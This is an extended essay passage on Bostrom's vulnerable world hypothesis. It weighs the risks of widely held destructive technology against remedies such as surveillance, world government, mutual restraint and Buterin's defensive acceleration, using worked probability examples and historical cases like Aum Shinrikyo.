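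We might try to shrink the residual through better mental health care or by drawing people away from violent movements. Bostrom thinks that even halving it would cut Type-1 risk by only about 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive the next dangerous technology would be. He treats each tenfold step in destructiveness as roughly equally likely. Devastation would take about 1,200 attackers if the technology enabled each to kill a million people, but only two if each could kill a billion.

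Suppose, for example, that 10,000 people are willing and able to attack, and that the number needed for devastation is equally likely to lie between 1 and 10, 10 and 100, 100 and 1,000, or 1,000 and 10,000. Halving the number of willing attackers to 5,000 prevents devastation only if more than 5,000 are needed. If the probability is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the chance of that is about 7.5 per cent, because the stretch from 5,000 to 10,000 covers about 30 per cent of the last of the four ranges.

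That estimate applies when far more people are willing and able to attack than the disaster requires. Halving *p* reduces the risk by a much larger proportion when few people hold the technology. With 10,000 holders and *s* = 1, it cuts the risk from about 1 per cent to about half a per cent, whereas with ten million holders the risk stays above 99 per cent. Bostrom accepts that a new biological technique may at first require expertise and a particular kind of laboratory, and that closer screening of the people who work there could then reduce the risk substantially for a few years.

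Ćirković adds that the membership of the residual can change. He thinks totalitarian governments and ideologies create many of its members, and he worries that heavy surveillance could radicalise more people than it stops. His main example is Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death in the Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A fictional case isn't evidence of how often this happens, but if he is even partly right, *p* depends on how governments behave, and measures to control the holders could raise *p*.

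Wide access can also lead to disaster when nobody intends it. Sotos counts incompetence and faulty design among the ways a holder of such technology might end civilization. Bostrom mentions what he and two colleagues call the unilateralist's curse, which arises when several people share the same goals but each can act alone on their own judgement. Suppose twenty careful laboratories each have an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe to publish a dangerous result. The chance that at least one of them publishes is about 64 per cent, and the laboratory that most underestimates the danger decides for all of them.

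### When two holders are already too many

A Type-2a vulnerability can exist without an apocalyptic residual, even if only a few actors have the destructive technology. In Bostrom's "safe first strike" example, only large states can build nuclear weapons, but the weapons are easier to destroy on the ground than they are in reality, submarines are easy to track, and nobody can detect a missile launch in time to respond. Whichever side strikes first can then wipe out the other's arsenal and survive relatively unharmed.

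Suppose a government rates the harm from striking first at 10, because of fallout and lost trade, the harm from suffering a first strike at 100, and the harm from continued peace at zero. On average, it does better to strike if it thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above 10 per cent. The enemy is doing the same sum, and each side knows the other is. Even if both sincerely prefer peace, like Ruth and Owen with their pistols, a rumour or a military exercise could push either side's estimate above 10 per cent, which would give the other good reason to raise its own.

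Equal power does not help here, because each side fears the other's weapons. A third nuclear state would add another possible attacker. Disarming only one side would remove the race to strike first, but would leave that side at the other's mercy. The risk from two holders can be as alarming as the risk from millions. If each of two governments had a 3 per cent chance per year of striking first, the chance of a strike within twenty years would be about 70 per cent.

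Waltz's case for nuclear weapons depended on arsenals that could survive a first strike, and by the mid-1960s both superpowers seemed to have them, largely thanks to submarines. Bostrom suggests that this belief may have been mistaken. He quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who recalled that the Americans could once identify individual Soviet submarines and knew exactly where they were. He also notes that better sensors, drones and AI could now make small arsenals easier to find. If so, states that followed Waltz's advice could become targets instead of being secure.

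Changing motives is more promising in this case than in Type-1. With only a handful of governments involved, it may help a great deal if two of them come to trust each other. For example, nobody would worry about a first-strike advantage between Finland and Sweden. Changing the minds of a few governments is difficult, but easier than changing the minds of nearly everyone in the apocalyptic residual.

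### Is the world becoming more vulnerable?

The economist Robin Hanson's *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018) responded to Bostrom's paper before its journal publication. Hanson had often heard that guns, germs, aircraft and computer hacking were enabling small groups to do ever more damage, but he had never seen data over time that showed it. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people today than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, a researcher who had plotted an index of how lethal weapons are. The index rises ever faster up to the hydrogen bomb, but nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heaviest weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

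This is good evidence against the claim that individuals have been growing steadily more dangerous. Support teams also matter, because a weapon that needs hundreds of people gives each of them a chance to refuse or inform the police, much as a coup can fail when soldiers stay in their barracks. But the vulnerable-world hypothesis does not depend on a steady trend. In the easy-nukes world, a graph of the damage one person could do would have looked flat until somebody tried combining the glass, the metal and the battery.

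Experts can miss such a jump even when it is close. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff of the American armed forces in the Second World War and a former teacher of physics and chemistry, said the atomic bomb "will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives". Nielsen also argues that a very easy route to destruction could exist even though none has turned up yet. Over billions of years, random natural processes have produced only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, and people who understand the physics can search directly for dangerous ones.

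Nielsen illustrates this with an imaginary planet that has an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and deserts of magnesium sand, each grain with a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. If a chemist there made some oxygen and a strong spark, the sand could catch fire, and the burning magnesium would split the carbon dioxide and release more oxygen. The fire might then spread across the planet. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, but the example shows how a world could be vulnerable without its inhabitants suspecting it until their science improved.

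It also shows that danger depends on the surroundings as well as the invention. The same fire would not spread across a planet of ordinary sand. On Earth, flame-retardant materials, fire brigades and building regulations make fire much less dangerous. Nielsen therefore thinks we should consider a society's whole collection of technologies and institutions, instead of asking whether one invention is a black ball. On this view, a discovery could be disastrous today but manageable in thirty years.

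Nielsen's "Friendly World Hypothesis" is roughly the opposite of Bostrom's view. The hypothesis is that technology is extremely unlikely ever to make the end of civilization near-inevitable, even if the world stays semi-anarchic. Nielsen believed this for most of his life but now has doubts. He thinks much of the disagreement depends on whether "recipes for ruin" exist, meaning cheap and simple instructions for causing catastrophe. He accepts that nobody can test this in the usual way, because it concerns every technology people might ever develop. Fire, pandemics and nuclear weapons show that nature holds some very large and unexpected dangers, but they don't show that a single danger can be cheap, simple and impossible to contain.

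Bostrom calls it an open question whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, and says only that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The evidence supports that claim but doesn't support a particular probability, so it is hard to say how much freedom or useful research people should give up because of the hypothesis.

Hanson raises a related worry, citing the lawyers' saying that bad cases make bad law. Extreme stories about too little government can be countered with equally extreme stories about too much. He doubts anyone can weigh them well, and he thinks existing governments handle extreme scenarios especially badly.

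### Aum Shinrikyo

The formula depends on people who both want to kill on a huge scale and are able to, and such people seem to be very rare. Most violent groups want something that mass death would not give them, such as territory or recognition. Those who do want mass death may find it hard to recruit skilled colleagues and keep them working together for years. If so, *p* among competent people could be far below one in a million.

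The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the most important exception. It released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen people. It had also tried to make biological weapons. Philipp Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls this the most extensive known biological weapons programme by a non-state group. He counts only one other known non-state attempt to make biological weapons and spread them as an aerosol, or to use anthrax: the anthrax letters sent to American media offices and Congress in 2001.

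Aum's biological programme failed. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, used insiders' accounts to describe the cult's difficulties in producing its weapons. The cult had these difficulties despite its determination, which supports the view that such attacks are much harder than they look on paper. In the formula, *s* was low even for an organised group that had chosen mass killing as a goal.

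However, Bleek concludes that repeated failures did not dissuade the cult, so it would have been wrong in this case to assume one attempt per attacker. Bostrom notes that al-Qaeda also sought nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks both groups would probably have used them. The two cases suggest that *p* is not zero and that *s* is a large part of the reason there has been no catastrophe.

According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), several senior American politicians and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. About twenty-five years after Aum's activity, terrorists had still not carried out an attack on that scale. This record counts against the gloomier forecasts, because if the true risk had been 10 per cent a year, there would have been only about a 7 per cent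 chance of twenty-five years without such an attack. But the record can't rule out a risk of 2 per cent a year, which would have left about a 60 per cent chance of no attack in twenty-five years. Even that risk would make an attack more likely than not within thirty-five years.

NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* calls the cult a key data point because analysts have so few cases to study. We can infer little from a handful of cases, from a time when biological weapons were very hard to make, about how many people would try if the work became easy. Aum was determined, but its biological weapons programme failed with the methods available in the 1990s. That failure would offer little reassurance if a new technology removed the obstacles the group met.

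## Surveillance, central control and shared restraint as remedies

If technical difficulty no longer stopped groups like Aum Shinrikyo, something else would have to stop them. Bostrom finds most of the options too weak to rely on. Ending all research is unrealistic, and he thinks permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. Secrecy and controls on materials would fail against anything as simple as the bomb in his thought experiment. He concludes that general protection would require police who can reliably stop people before they act, and global governance strong enough to make every state cooperate.

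### Controlling a few dangerous tools

Governments could start with a much less drastic measure. A DNA synthesis machine builds strands of DNA from a sequence typed into a computer, so its owner may not need a natural sample of a virus to make one. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies should provide DNA synthesis as a service, rather than anyone being able to buy a machine. A scientist would send in a sequence, and the company could check who the customer was before posting the DNA.

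He also suggests licences for amateur genetic engineering, better tracking of key materials and equipment, and background checks for staff in certain laboratories. American institutions that handle dangerous pathogens must already assess whether employees are suitable, and federal agencies vet them too. But someone rejected in one country can look for another with laxer rules. The checks also focus on samples of microbes, although the danger increasingly lies in information and technology.

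Restrictions can also block peaceful uses of a technology without stopping dangerous ones. Bostrom advises against work on laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium that could need less energy and a smaller plant. A ban would bind companies that want fuel for power stations, but a government like North Korea's would probably ignore it.

Narrow measures reduce the number of holders of a dangerous technique, which works well as long as the technique depends on something that a few suppliers control. They also give those suppliers only a little power over everyone else. A company that refuses a DNA order blocks one kind of purchase, and the customer can try a competitor. The suppliers' power grows if all the companies share a blacklist and nobody on it can find out why they were listed.

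### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates preventive policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching them.

In the system Bostrom imagines, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in several directions. The tag sends encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI programs classify the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the programs send the recording to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches it. The officer can ask the wearer to explain or to show more of the room, and can send an inspector, a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own. The programs blur intimate parts of the body and can hide faces until an investigation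 needs them, and both software and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers how people might misuse such a system.

He estimates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. In 2019, when he published the estimate, there were about 7.7 billion people, so the total would have been about $1.08 trillion. World GDP was about $88 trillion at market exchange rates, so the share would have been about 1.2 per cent. It is below 1 per cent if GDP is adjusted for the lower prices in poorer countries. He thinks the system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime.

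Staffing might be manageable too. If the programs wrongly flagged each of eight billion people once a year, there would be about 22 million false alarms a day. An officer who spent five minutes on each could clear 96 in an eight-hour shift, so about 230,000 officers would need to be on duty each day.

Reliability is harder to achieve. If ten million people had the technology and one in a million of them attacked, the police would have to stop 999 of every 1,000 attempts to keep the chance of a catastrophe below 1 per cent. If all eight billion people had it, there would be about 8,000 attackers, and the police could let no more than about one in 800,000 succeed. No police force has come close to this. Bostrom says only that a state making full use of today's technology could plausibly deal with a considerable part of the range of Type-1 vulnerabilities, in which individuals or small groups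 can cause the devastation.

Without universal monitoring, a frightened government might lock up anyone who seemed to have more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. Bostrom thinks that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Achieving even that ratio would require good evidence. If one person in a million is a plotter, the police need a warning sign that every plotter shows but only about one innocent person in ten thousand does. Among eight billion people, it would pick out 8,000 plotters and 800,000 innocent people. Bostrom also mentions milder measures than imprisonment, such as barring suspects from the necessary equipment or making only people on a watch list wear the tags.

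### Surveillance held in reserve

Bostrom considers building a worldwide monitoring system before a dangerous technology appears and leaving most of it switched off. The system would take many years to build, and waiting for the technology to appear could leave too little time. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anybody could use it to kill millions.

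A republican would object that the government is still a kindly master. If people's homes contain cameras that the government has promised not to switch on, the residents depend on the goodwill of whoever controls the cameras, now and after the next election or coup. Restraint in using the system reduces interference, but on the republican view it does not remove domination.

Bostrom recognises much of this danger. He calls such a system "turnkey totalitarianism" and quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who warns that even a scrupulously used network of household cameras would be hard to dismantle and too useful to a government that wanted to abuse it. But Bostrom argues that building such a system could reduce the risk of tyranny if the alternative were a cruder one built in a panic after the first attack.

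His better answer is what he calls structured transparency. Several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. This reduces domination on Pettit's definition because it makes the system harder to use at will, rather than just asking those who control it to be kind.

How much protection shared control gives depends on how many keyholders must agree and whether they decide independently. Suppose five keyholders each have a 10 per cent chance of going along with an abuse and a 95 per cent chance of agreeing to act in a real emergency. If they decide independently and all five must agree, the chance of abuse is one in 100,000, but the system fails to start in almost a quarter of emergencies. If any three are enough, the chance of abuse is still below 1 per cent, and the system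 starts in 99.9 per cent of emergencies. But if one president appoints all five and they vote as a bloc, the chance of abuse returns to 10 per cent under either rule, the same as with a single keyholder.

### A single authority for the world

Good policing in most countries would not be enough against a virus that could kill billions after a single release. Bostrom argues that even one state without adequate controls would be unacceptable, including a well-governed state that refused them because its constitution protected privacy. The other states would need some way to make it comply.

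Domestic surveillance also does little about Type-2a dangers, in which powerful states have reasons to attack, and it may make them worse by giving governments more control over the people and money they need for war. Against these dangers, Bostrom wants an authority that can forbid states to use the technology and inspect them as closely as necessary. For nuclear weapons, the authority might order every state to disarm, and it might keep an arsenal itself in case a state cheated.

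He doubts that states would create such an authority quickly in a crisis. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, and eliminating the weapons could have saved more than ten trillion dollars, but decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. He says that, for the purposes of the vulnerable world hypothesis, it would in theory be enough for one superpower to become dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in a dire emergency. He claims only that this would stop the devastation, not that such a world would be just. Republicans would consider it among the clearest cases of domination, because every other country would depend on that superpower's opinion of what counted as an emergency.

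Bostrom concedes many of the drawbacks of surveillance and world government. Surveillance could help despots put down rebellions, and an intolerant majority could use it to hunt for people with unpopular beliefs. People who thought everything they did was recorded might become bland and cautious. A world government could come to be ruled by a harmful ideology, and no other country would remain as an example of a better way to live. He doesn't say whether the benefits outweigh these drawbacks.

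Critics of his remedy argue that it could increase the risk of catastrophe. Their first point is that a government able to solve a problem may not want to. Governments subsidise fossil fuels and water-intensive crops at home, even though no foreign rival prevents them from stopping. These subsidies persist because the farmers and companies who gain care more than the taxpayers who pay. A world government could spread such costs over billions of people, who would notice them even less.

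A world government would also need to stay in power to do its job, which would give it reasons to crush opponents and find scapegoats. The Khmer Rouge killed roughly a fifth of Cambodia's people in under four years. A world government that killed the same share of people would pass Bostrom's 15 per cent threshold for the devastation of civilization, and nobody could flee across a border or hope for a foreign army to intervene. Such a government would want the most dangerous weapons for itself. It might also hold back inventions that could threaten its rule, including some that would protect people. The AI system at the centre of the Panopticon would also be dangerous, because it would observe almost everyone and could summon armed police.

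The critics would rather have more inventors working faster, so that protective inventions arrive soon after the dangerous ones or before them. If a vaccine comes ten years after the virus, doubling the pace of all research cuts the dangerous period to five years. This helps only if every danger has a remedy that people can find and afford. Faster research also brings the next danger sooner.

The case against world government is weaker the more likely the vulnerable world hypothesis is to be true. Suppose that, if the hypothesis is true, the chance of devastation without strong controls is 95 per cent, and that a world government would remove this risk. Someone who gives the hypothesis a 10 per cent chance of being true should want that government only if its own chance of causing a comparable disaster is below 9.5 per cent. Someone who thinks the hypothesis is probably true could accept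 a much more dangerous government. Nobody has a good estimate of how likely the hypothesis is or how dangerous the government would be, and the comparison leaves out the freedom people would lose even if the government never killed anyone.

### Restraint without a master

In *Bounding Power*, first published in 2006, the political scientist Daniel Deudney (2010) argues that security means avoiding both anarchy and hierarchy, and he thinks people can avoid both. Nothing reliably restrains violence between neighbours in anarchy, where no common authority exists, or violence by the ruler in hierarchy, where order comes from subordination.

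John Locke, whom Deudney cites in *The Philadelphian system* (1995), wrote that a person exposed to the arbitrary power of one man who commands 100,000 others is in a much worse condition than a person exposed to the arbitrary power of 100,000 single men. This was plausible when a single man had a sword or a musket, but it is much less plausible if each of the 100,000 has a virus that can kill as many people as the commander's army could.

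Deudney's theory accounts for such changes. The area that needs common restraint grows as weapons reach further and destroy more, because a state of a given size becomes less able to protect its people. Europe's medium-sized states proved too small to do so in the Second World War, and since nuclear missiles arrived, even a state the size of a continent cannot keep its people safe in a major war. He concludes that restraint now has to cover the whole world.

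Deudney's alternative to anarchy and hierarchy is negarchy, in which the parties restrain one another and none commands the rest. For example, two people who distrust each other might each hold one key to a safe with two locks, so that neither can open it alone. Craig explains in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* why Deudney thinks a world government could work like this. Ordinary states keep armies because they have foreign enemies, and they can turn those armies on their own people. A world government would have no foreign enemies, so its founders could deny it the means of repression from the start.

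Deudney's historical example is the American union between 1787 and 1861. The federal government had no monopoly of legitimate force, so it was not a full state. The member states had their own militias and an equal vote in the Senate, and a network of vetoes made it difficult for anyone to act without wide agreement. But the members were not independent countries. The Constitution barred them from making treaties, and they needed the consent of Congress to keep troops in peacetime, or to go to war unless they were invaded or in imminent danger. Alexis de Tocqueville described the union as twenty-four small sovereign nations.

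The arrangement had faults that matter to anyone who wants to copy it. Deudney accepts that its origins owed something to particular conditions of time and place, and that the Civil War ended it. That war killed more than 600,000 people, and a similar breakdown between members with nuclear or biological weapons could kill far more. Nearly four million people in the union were also enslaved by 1860. The restraints that protected the states from federal domination helped protect slave owners from interference, and slavery ended only after the federal government defeated the southern states. Mutual restraint between governments can therefore leave people they govern completely unfree.

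Shared restraint also does not deal with every kind of attacker. Two governments that can inspect each other's missiles may have less reason to strike first, but their agreement does nothing about a lone scientist in either country unless they also police their own laboratories. Shared restraint and surveillance could work together, because governments bound by such an agreement might also watch one another's police, which would make it harder for any of them to use domestic surveillance as it liked.

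### Who would run it?

Inoguchi (2008), reviewing Deudney's book *Bounding Power*, found that it did not make clear how the world would reach such a government. He asked how it could do so without too much violence and "too stiffening a hierarchy", since the theory's purpose is to avoid both. He wondered whether the United States would have to follow the example of Elizabeth I, who, in his account, established absolute rule by weakening the other powers in England. Marquis and Coyne are more dismissive in *The Philadelphian System and International Federalism*, rejecting the idea that the American arrangement could be applied successfully between nations.

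Craig gives the fullest version of this objection and supports it with the history of the first international attempt to control nuclear weapons. In 1946 a report for the American State Department proposed that the United States gradually hand its atomic materials and facilities to a United Nations commission. Other countries would accept inspection and be barred from building bombs. President Truman's government worried that the Soviet Union would cheat. The Joint Chiefs of Staff said that even a 99 per cent guarantee against cheating would not be good enough.

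The financier Bernard Baruch then presented a tougher plan to the United Nations. The United States would give up nothing until a full inspection system was in place, and no member of the Security Council could veto action against a country caught with a secret bomb project. Stalin had such a project and knew that the Americans knew about it. He also saw that only the United States could supply most of the inspectors and the armed forces to back them. In Craig's view, the plan looked international but would have meant American rule, and the Soviet Union would never have accepted it.

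Craig thinks Deudney's proposal has the same weakness today. Nuclear weapons are small and easy to hide, so any system that reliably prevented cheating would need intrusive inspectors and enough force to compel a powerful state, which would make it hierarchical. If the United States led it, Russia and China would refuse to join, the members would keep their own weapons to deter them, and the world would look much as it does now. Craig thinks that only a true world state, with a monopoly over the weapons of war, could solve the problem permanently, and that other powers would accept one only if no single country controlled it.

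This is a serious objection to a world order that promises complete disarmament, but it is weaker against more modest agreements. Two rivals can accept mutual restraints and let each other's inspectors count missiles without creating a police force above them or giving either side command over the other. Each can still withdraw if the other cheats. Such an agreement leaves more danger than Deudney would accept, and it would be harder to extend to biology, because a laboratory is easier to hide than a missile silo.

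### When restraint does not dominate

Republicans think people can be restrained without being dominated. A speed limit interferes with drivers, but the police officer who enforces it does not dominate them if they helped choose the law, can challenge a fine in court and can vote to change the limit. Similar conditions apply to controls on dangerous technology, but are harder to meet.

The people subject to the controls have to share in controlling them. Bostrom suggests that the Panopticon's programs could send a suspicious recording, with the person's identity hidden, to a hundred randomly chosen citizens, and pass it to the authorities only if at least ten voted for further investigation. This would limit what individual officers could do, but the citizens would see only what the programs selected, under instructions written by somebody else. The low threshold also protects minorities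 poorly. If a tenth of the population disliked a religious group and could recognise its customs on the recording, an average panel would contain the ten votes needed. To have real control, citizens would also need a say in the instructions, the choice of keyholders and the punishment of officials who broke the rules.

People also need to be able to contest particular decisions before someone independent of the officials who made them. A biologist who cannot order DNA needs to know why, and so does someone who loses access to a powerful AI system. Secrecy makes this difficult, because explaining why a sequence is dangerous may teach people how to misuse it. Szilard faced the same problem when he wanted physicists to stop publishing. A hearing that keeps some evidence from the affected person is worse than an open one, but much better than none. In some cases involving secret evidence, British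 courts appoint security-cleared lawyers, known as special advocates, who can see the evidence and argue on the person's behalf but generally cannot discuss it with them afterwards.

Finally, the people under a system of restraint have to be able to end it. A legislature could make the powers expire every two years unless it voted to renew them, although they might then expire while the danger remains. For DNA synthesis, ending the restriction would mean letting people buy the machines again. Ending a worldwide system of cameras would be much harder, because the officials who ran it could watch anyone organising to remove it. Even if the legal powers expired, the officials would keep much of their control over the public until somebody took the cameras down.

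## The case for defensive acceleration

Long before he described the freedom tag, Bostrom proposed a milder way of dealing with dangerous inventions. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he doubted that anyone could prevent the development of a technology with large commercial potential, but he thought people could influence the order in which technologies arrive. He wanted to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones so that protection would arrive first, an approach he called differential technological development. In biology, for example, he wanted more research into vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and he wanted to delay biological weapons as long as possible.

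The order in which technologies arrive matters even if people eventually invent all of them. If a virus is ten years away and its vaccine is twenty, doubling the pace of all research only halves the gap between them, to five years. Doubling the pace of vaccine work alone would make them arrive at the same time.

Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, renamed this idea d/acc, or defensive acceleration, and gave it a political purpose. The "d" also stands for decentralised, democratic and differential. Fortune (2023) reported that he was responding to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had called for renewed enthusiasm about technology and markets. Buterin shares much of that enthusiasm, but he thinks the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that pursuing profit won't by itself lead to the right direction.

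### Protection without a protector

Bostrom's principle is about which technologies come first but leaves open who should control them. A government could follow it by building a worldwide surveillance system before dangerous biotechnology becomes cheap. Buterin adds that defences must be open to everyone and must not require people to hand more power to a central authority. In his follow-up essay, *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) quotes the description of the freedom tag as an example of the centralised approach he wants to avoid.

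Buterin's main argument is that where attack is easy, people face a constant risk of catastrophe, and someone may offer to protect them and then stay in power permanently. If Ruth's district were full of raiders, she might ask Owen to guard her house, which would give him more power over her. She would have less reason to ask if she had a good wall. In *Balance of Power*, Buterin applies the same reasoning to whole societies. If defences keep pace with attack and everybody can use them, people have less reason to concentrate power out of fear.

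Defence also reduces the need for free societies to agree on whom to punish, which Buterin thinks they do badly. He saw a small example while advising Gitcoin Grants, which funds projects in the Ethereum community and gives extra weight to those with many supporters. After some of the money went to controversial Twitter influencers, he proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's funding. Many participants hated the idea. He notes that even very democratic organisations often leave such decisions to a central board. More secure computers reduce the need to invade people's privacy in pursuit of hackers, and getting vaccines sooner reduces the need to go after people who spread a disease.

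He rejects a general slowdown because delay leads to more deaths and because whoever secretly carries on will get ahead. He accepts that restraint can work for a time, as it has with nuclear weapons, but doesn't think it can work forever.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine arrive at a similar programme from an economic worry in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). The title refers to the resource curse, in which a government that lives on oil revenue needs its people's work and taxes less, and so has less reason to educate or listen to them. Drago and Laine fear that AI able to do most jobs would put governments and large companies everywhere in that position. They want to avert AI catastrophes with protective technology, spread AI that makes ordinary people more capable, and strengthen democratic institutions. Averting catastrophes makes it easier to spread AI, because the threat of them is a powerful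 argument for leaving it in a few hands. But defence alone wouldn't resolve their economic worry, because people who were safe from viruses and hackers could still depend for their income on whoever owned the AI.

### Four kinds of defence

Buterin divides defensive technology into physical, biological, cyber and informational defence. Physical defence includes missile shields, but he thinks people underrate infrastructure that keeps working after an attack. He argues that most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains rather than the blasts and initial radiation. An attacker can black out a region that depends on one power station with a single strike, but would have to hit villages one at a time if each had its own solar panels and batteries. Buterin would like food and vaccines to be as easy to produce locally. One of his favourite examples is Starlink, the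 satellite internet service that has helped keep Ukraine connected during the war. It protects Ukrainians from attacks on cables and masts, but it also makes them dependent on the single company that runs it and can decide who uses it.

The main mechanism in biological defence is cleaning shared air. Many dangerous viruses spread indoors on airborne particles. In a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Buterin suggested that filters or ultraviolet light could remove the average particle in about a minute instead of an hour. He imagined a plague that kills 45 per cent of those infected and that each infected person passes to 18 others, and he thought clean air might cut the 18 to nine or fewer. Early detection, masks and quickly made vaccines would have to reduce transmission further.

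An outbreak shrinks once each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Suppose clean air brings that number down to two, and masks and staying at home prevent 60 per cent of the remaining infections. The number falls to 0.8, and an outbreak of 1,000 cases dies out after about 5,000 in total. But if clean air only brings it down to nine, the same precautions leave it at 3.6 and the disease keeps spreading. Stopping the disease in Buterin's worst case therefore depends heavily on the vaccines. He hopes people around the world could have one within a month of an outbreak, preferably as a nasal spray they could give themselves.

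Cyber defence covers attacks where reasonable people agree on who the attacker is, such as theft from someone's online account. Buterin's most ambitious hope is for software that finds every bug in a program. Attackers would have it too, but developers could use it to fix their code before publishing it, leaving attackers nothing to exploit. He thinks this will probably lead to code without bugs, mathematically proven to have the properties its developers intended.

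People often disagree about who the attacker is in informational defence, because what some call misinformation others consider a legitimate opinion. Buterin's preferred example is Community Notes, the system on Twitter (now X) that lets users attach corrections to other people's posts. It favours notes approved by people with different political views over notes with the most votes, so no official has to decide what is true. Buterin acknowledges that some people find the results quite insufficient so far.

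### Mountains, islands and castles

Buterin supports his political claim with history. Switzerland gives its cantons a great deal of power and decides major questions by referendum, and he thinks this was possible partly because its mountains made it hard to invade. He makes a similar point about Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, where the anthropologist James C. Scott described communities that stayed out of reach of the lowland states. Buterin also cites the historian Sarah Paine's distinction between maritime and continental powers. On his reading, countries surrounded by sea can safely be open and trade, whereas people on the Eurasian steppe had to conquer or be conquered.

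Counterexamples are easy to find. Japan is a group of islands, but the Tokugawa shoguns, its hereditary military rulers, governed it for more than 250 years and for most of that time forbade their subjects to go abroad. North Korea is mountainous, and it is a dictatorship. Britain's navy protected its freedoms at home but also helped it rule hundreds of millions of people elsewhere. Even in Switzerland, Bern ruled the people of Vaud as subjects until 1798, and women could not vote in national elections until 1971. A few chosen examples cannot show how often secure places are free, and Buterin does not offer a systematic comparison. But these cases do suggest that a country can be well defended against foreign conquest and still be dominated by its own rulers.

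Buterin gives a counter-example himself when he says he wants defence like Switzerland's, "not like the lords and castles of medieval feudalism". Castles were excellent defences, but they were so expensive that only lords could build them, and they protected lords from their peasants and from any king who might have intervened on the peasants' behalf. The federal system in the early United States similarly protected slave owners.

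So the historical claim needs a qualification that Buterin's programme already contains. Strong defences support freedom when the weakest people can afford them and use them without depending on a patron. A cheap air filter meets this condition more easily than a private bunker or a missile shield.

### How good the defences must be

Buterin does not say how much protection would be enough. The formula for the vulnerable world can supply a condition once it includes *H*, the harm that each successful attack does. With *N* holders, a fraction *p* of whom attack in a given period with success rate *s*, the average harm is

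*N* × *p* × *s* × *H*

If *p* and *H* stay the same as a technology spreads, average harm falls only if the success rate falls by a larger factor than the number of holders rises. Suppose the technology spreads from 10,000 people to ten million, a thousandfold increase. If better defences make each attack a hundred times less likely to succeed, average harm still rises tenfold. For average harm to fall, each attack must become more than a thousand times less likely to succeed.

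Keeping the absolute risk low is just as demanding. To keep the chance of a catastrophe near 1 per cent with ten million holders and one attacker in a million, defences have to stop 99.9 per cent of attempts, the same standard the police have to meet in the Panopticon.

Several weaker defences could reach that figure together. If each of three layers stops 90 per cent of the attacks that reach it, only one attack in a thousand gets through. But this works only if the layers fail independently. If one attacker in a hundred knows a way around all three, the chance of a catastrophe rises to about 10 per cent. For example, an attacker might get around both air filters and masks by choosing a disease that spreads through food.

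If defenders can limit the damage from each successful attack, the condition applies to the product of *s* and *H*, so they can let more attacks through if each one does much less harm. The table compares four cases, again with ten million holders and an average of ten attempts. The death counts are illustrative.

| Defence | Attempts that succeed | Deaths per success | Average number of successes | Average deaths |
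|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100 million | 10 | 1 billion |
| Prevention | 0.1% | 100 million | 0.01 | 1 million |
| Containment | 100% | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Some of each | 10% | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |

Prevention leaves about a 99 per cent chance that nothing happens and a 1 per cent chance that 100 million people die. Containment makes some deaths almost certain but keeps the total far below what would threaten civilization. It also leaves more room for mistakes, because a single failure to stop an attacker isn't a disaster. This supports Buterin's emphasis on clean air and local supplies, which work after an attack has begun, even if nobody knows who the attacker is.

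Containment suits some dangers better than others. An epidemic takes weeks to spread, so there is time to interrupt it, and slightly better containment can be enough to make it shrink instead of grow. A nuclear explosion does much of its damage at once. In Bostrom's world of easy nuclear bombs, almost the only way to reduce the harm from each explosion would be to leave the cities, as people do in his optimistic ending.

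The condition also shows when diffusion can offset some of its own risks. Giving more people a virus only raises *N*, whereas giving more people a bug-finding program raises *N* but also lets developers repair their own software, which lowers *s* for everyone who attacks that software. Whether wide access makes people safer depends on which effect is larger, and this may differ between software and biology.

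### When a shield becomes a weapon

Many defences can also help an attacker. A criminal can use a bug finder to break into any program that nobody has repaired, and a missile shield may tempt a government to strike first if it thinks the shield could stop a weakened enemy's reply. Buterin accepts that technologies don't divide neatly into offensive and defensive. He thinks the distinction is still useful, much as the idea of freedom is, even though people disagree about whether taxes reduce it.

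He is especially wary of military technology. He told 80,000 Hours that engineers may build a weapon to defend Ukraine and find a year later that people are thinking about the war in Gaza instead. He also expects companies to describe whatever they are already doing as defensive. When he recommends something to the Ethereum community, he said, people change perhaps 10 per cent of what they do and redescribe the other 90 per cent.

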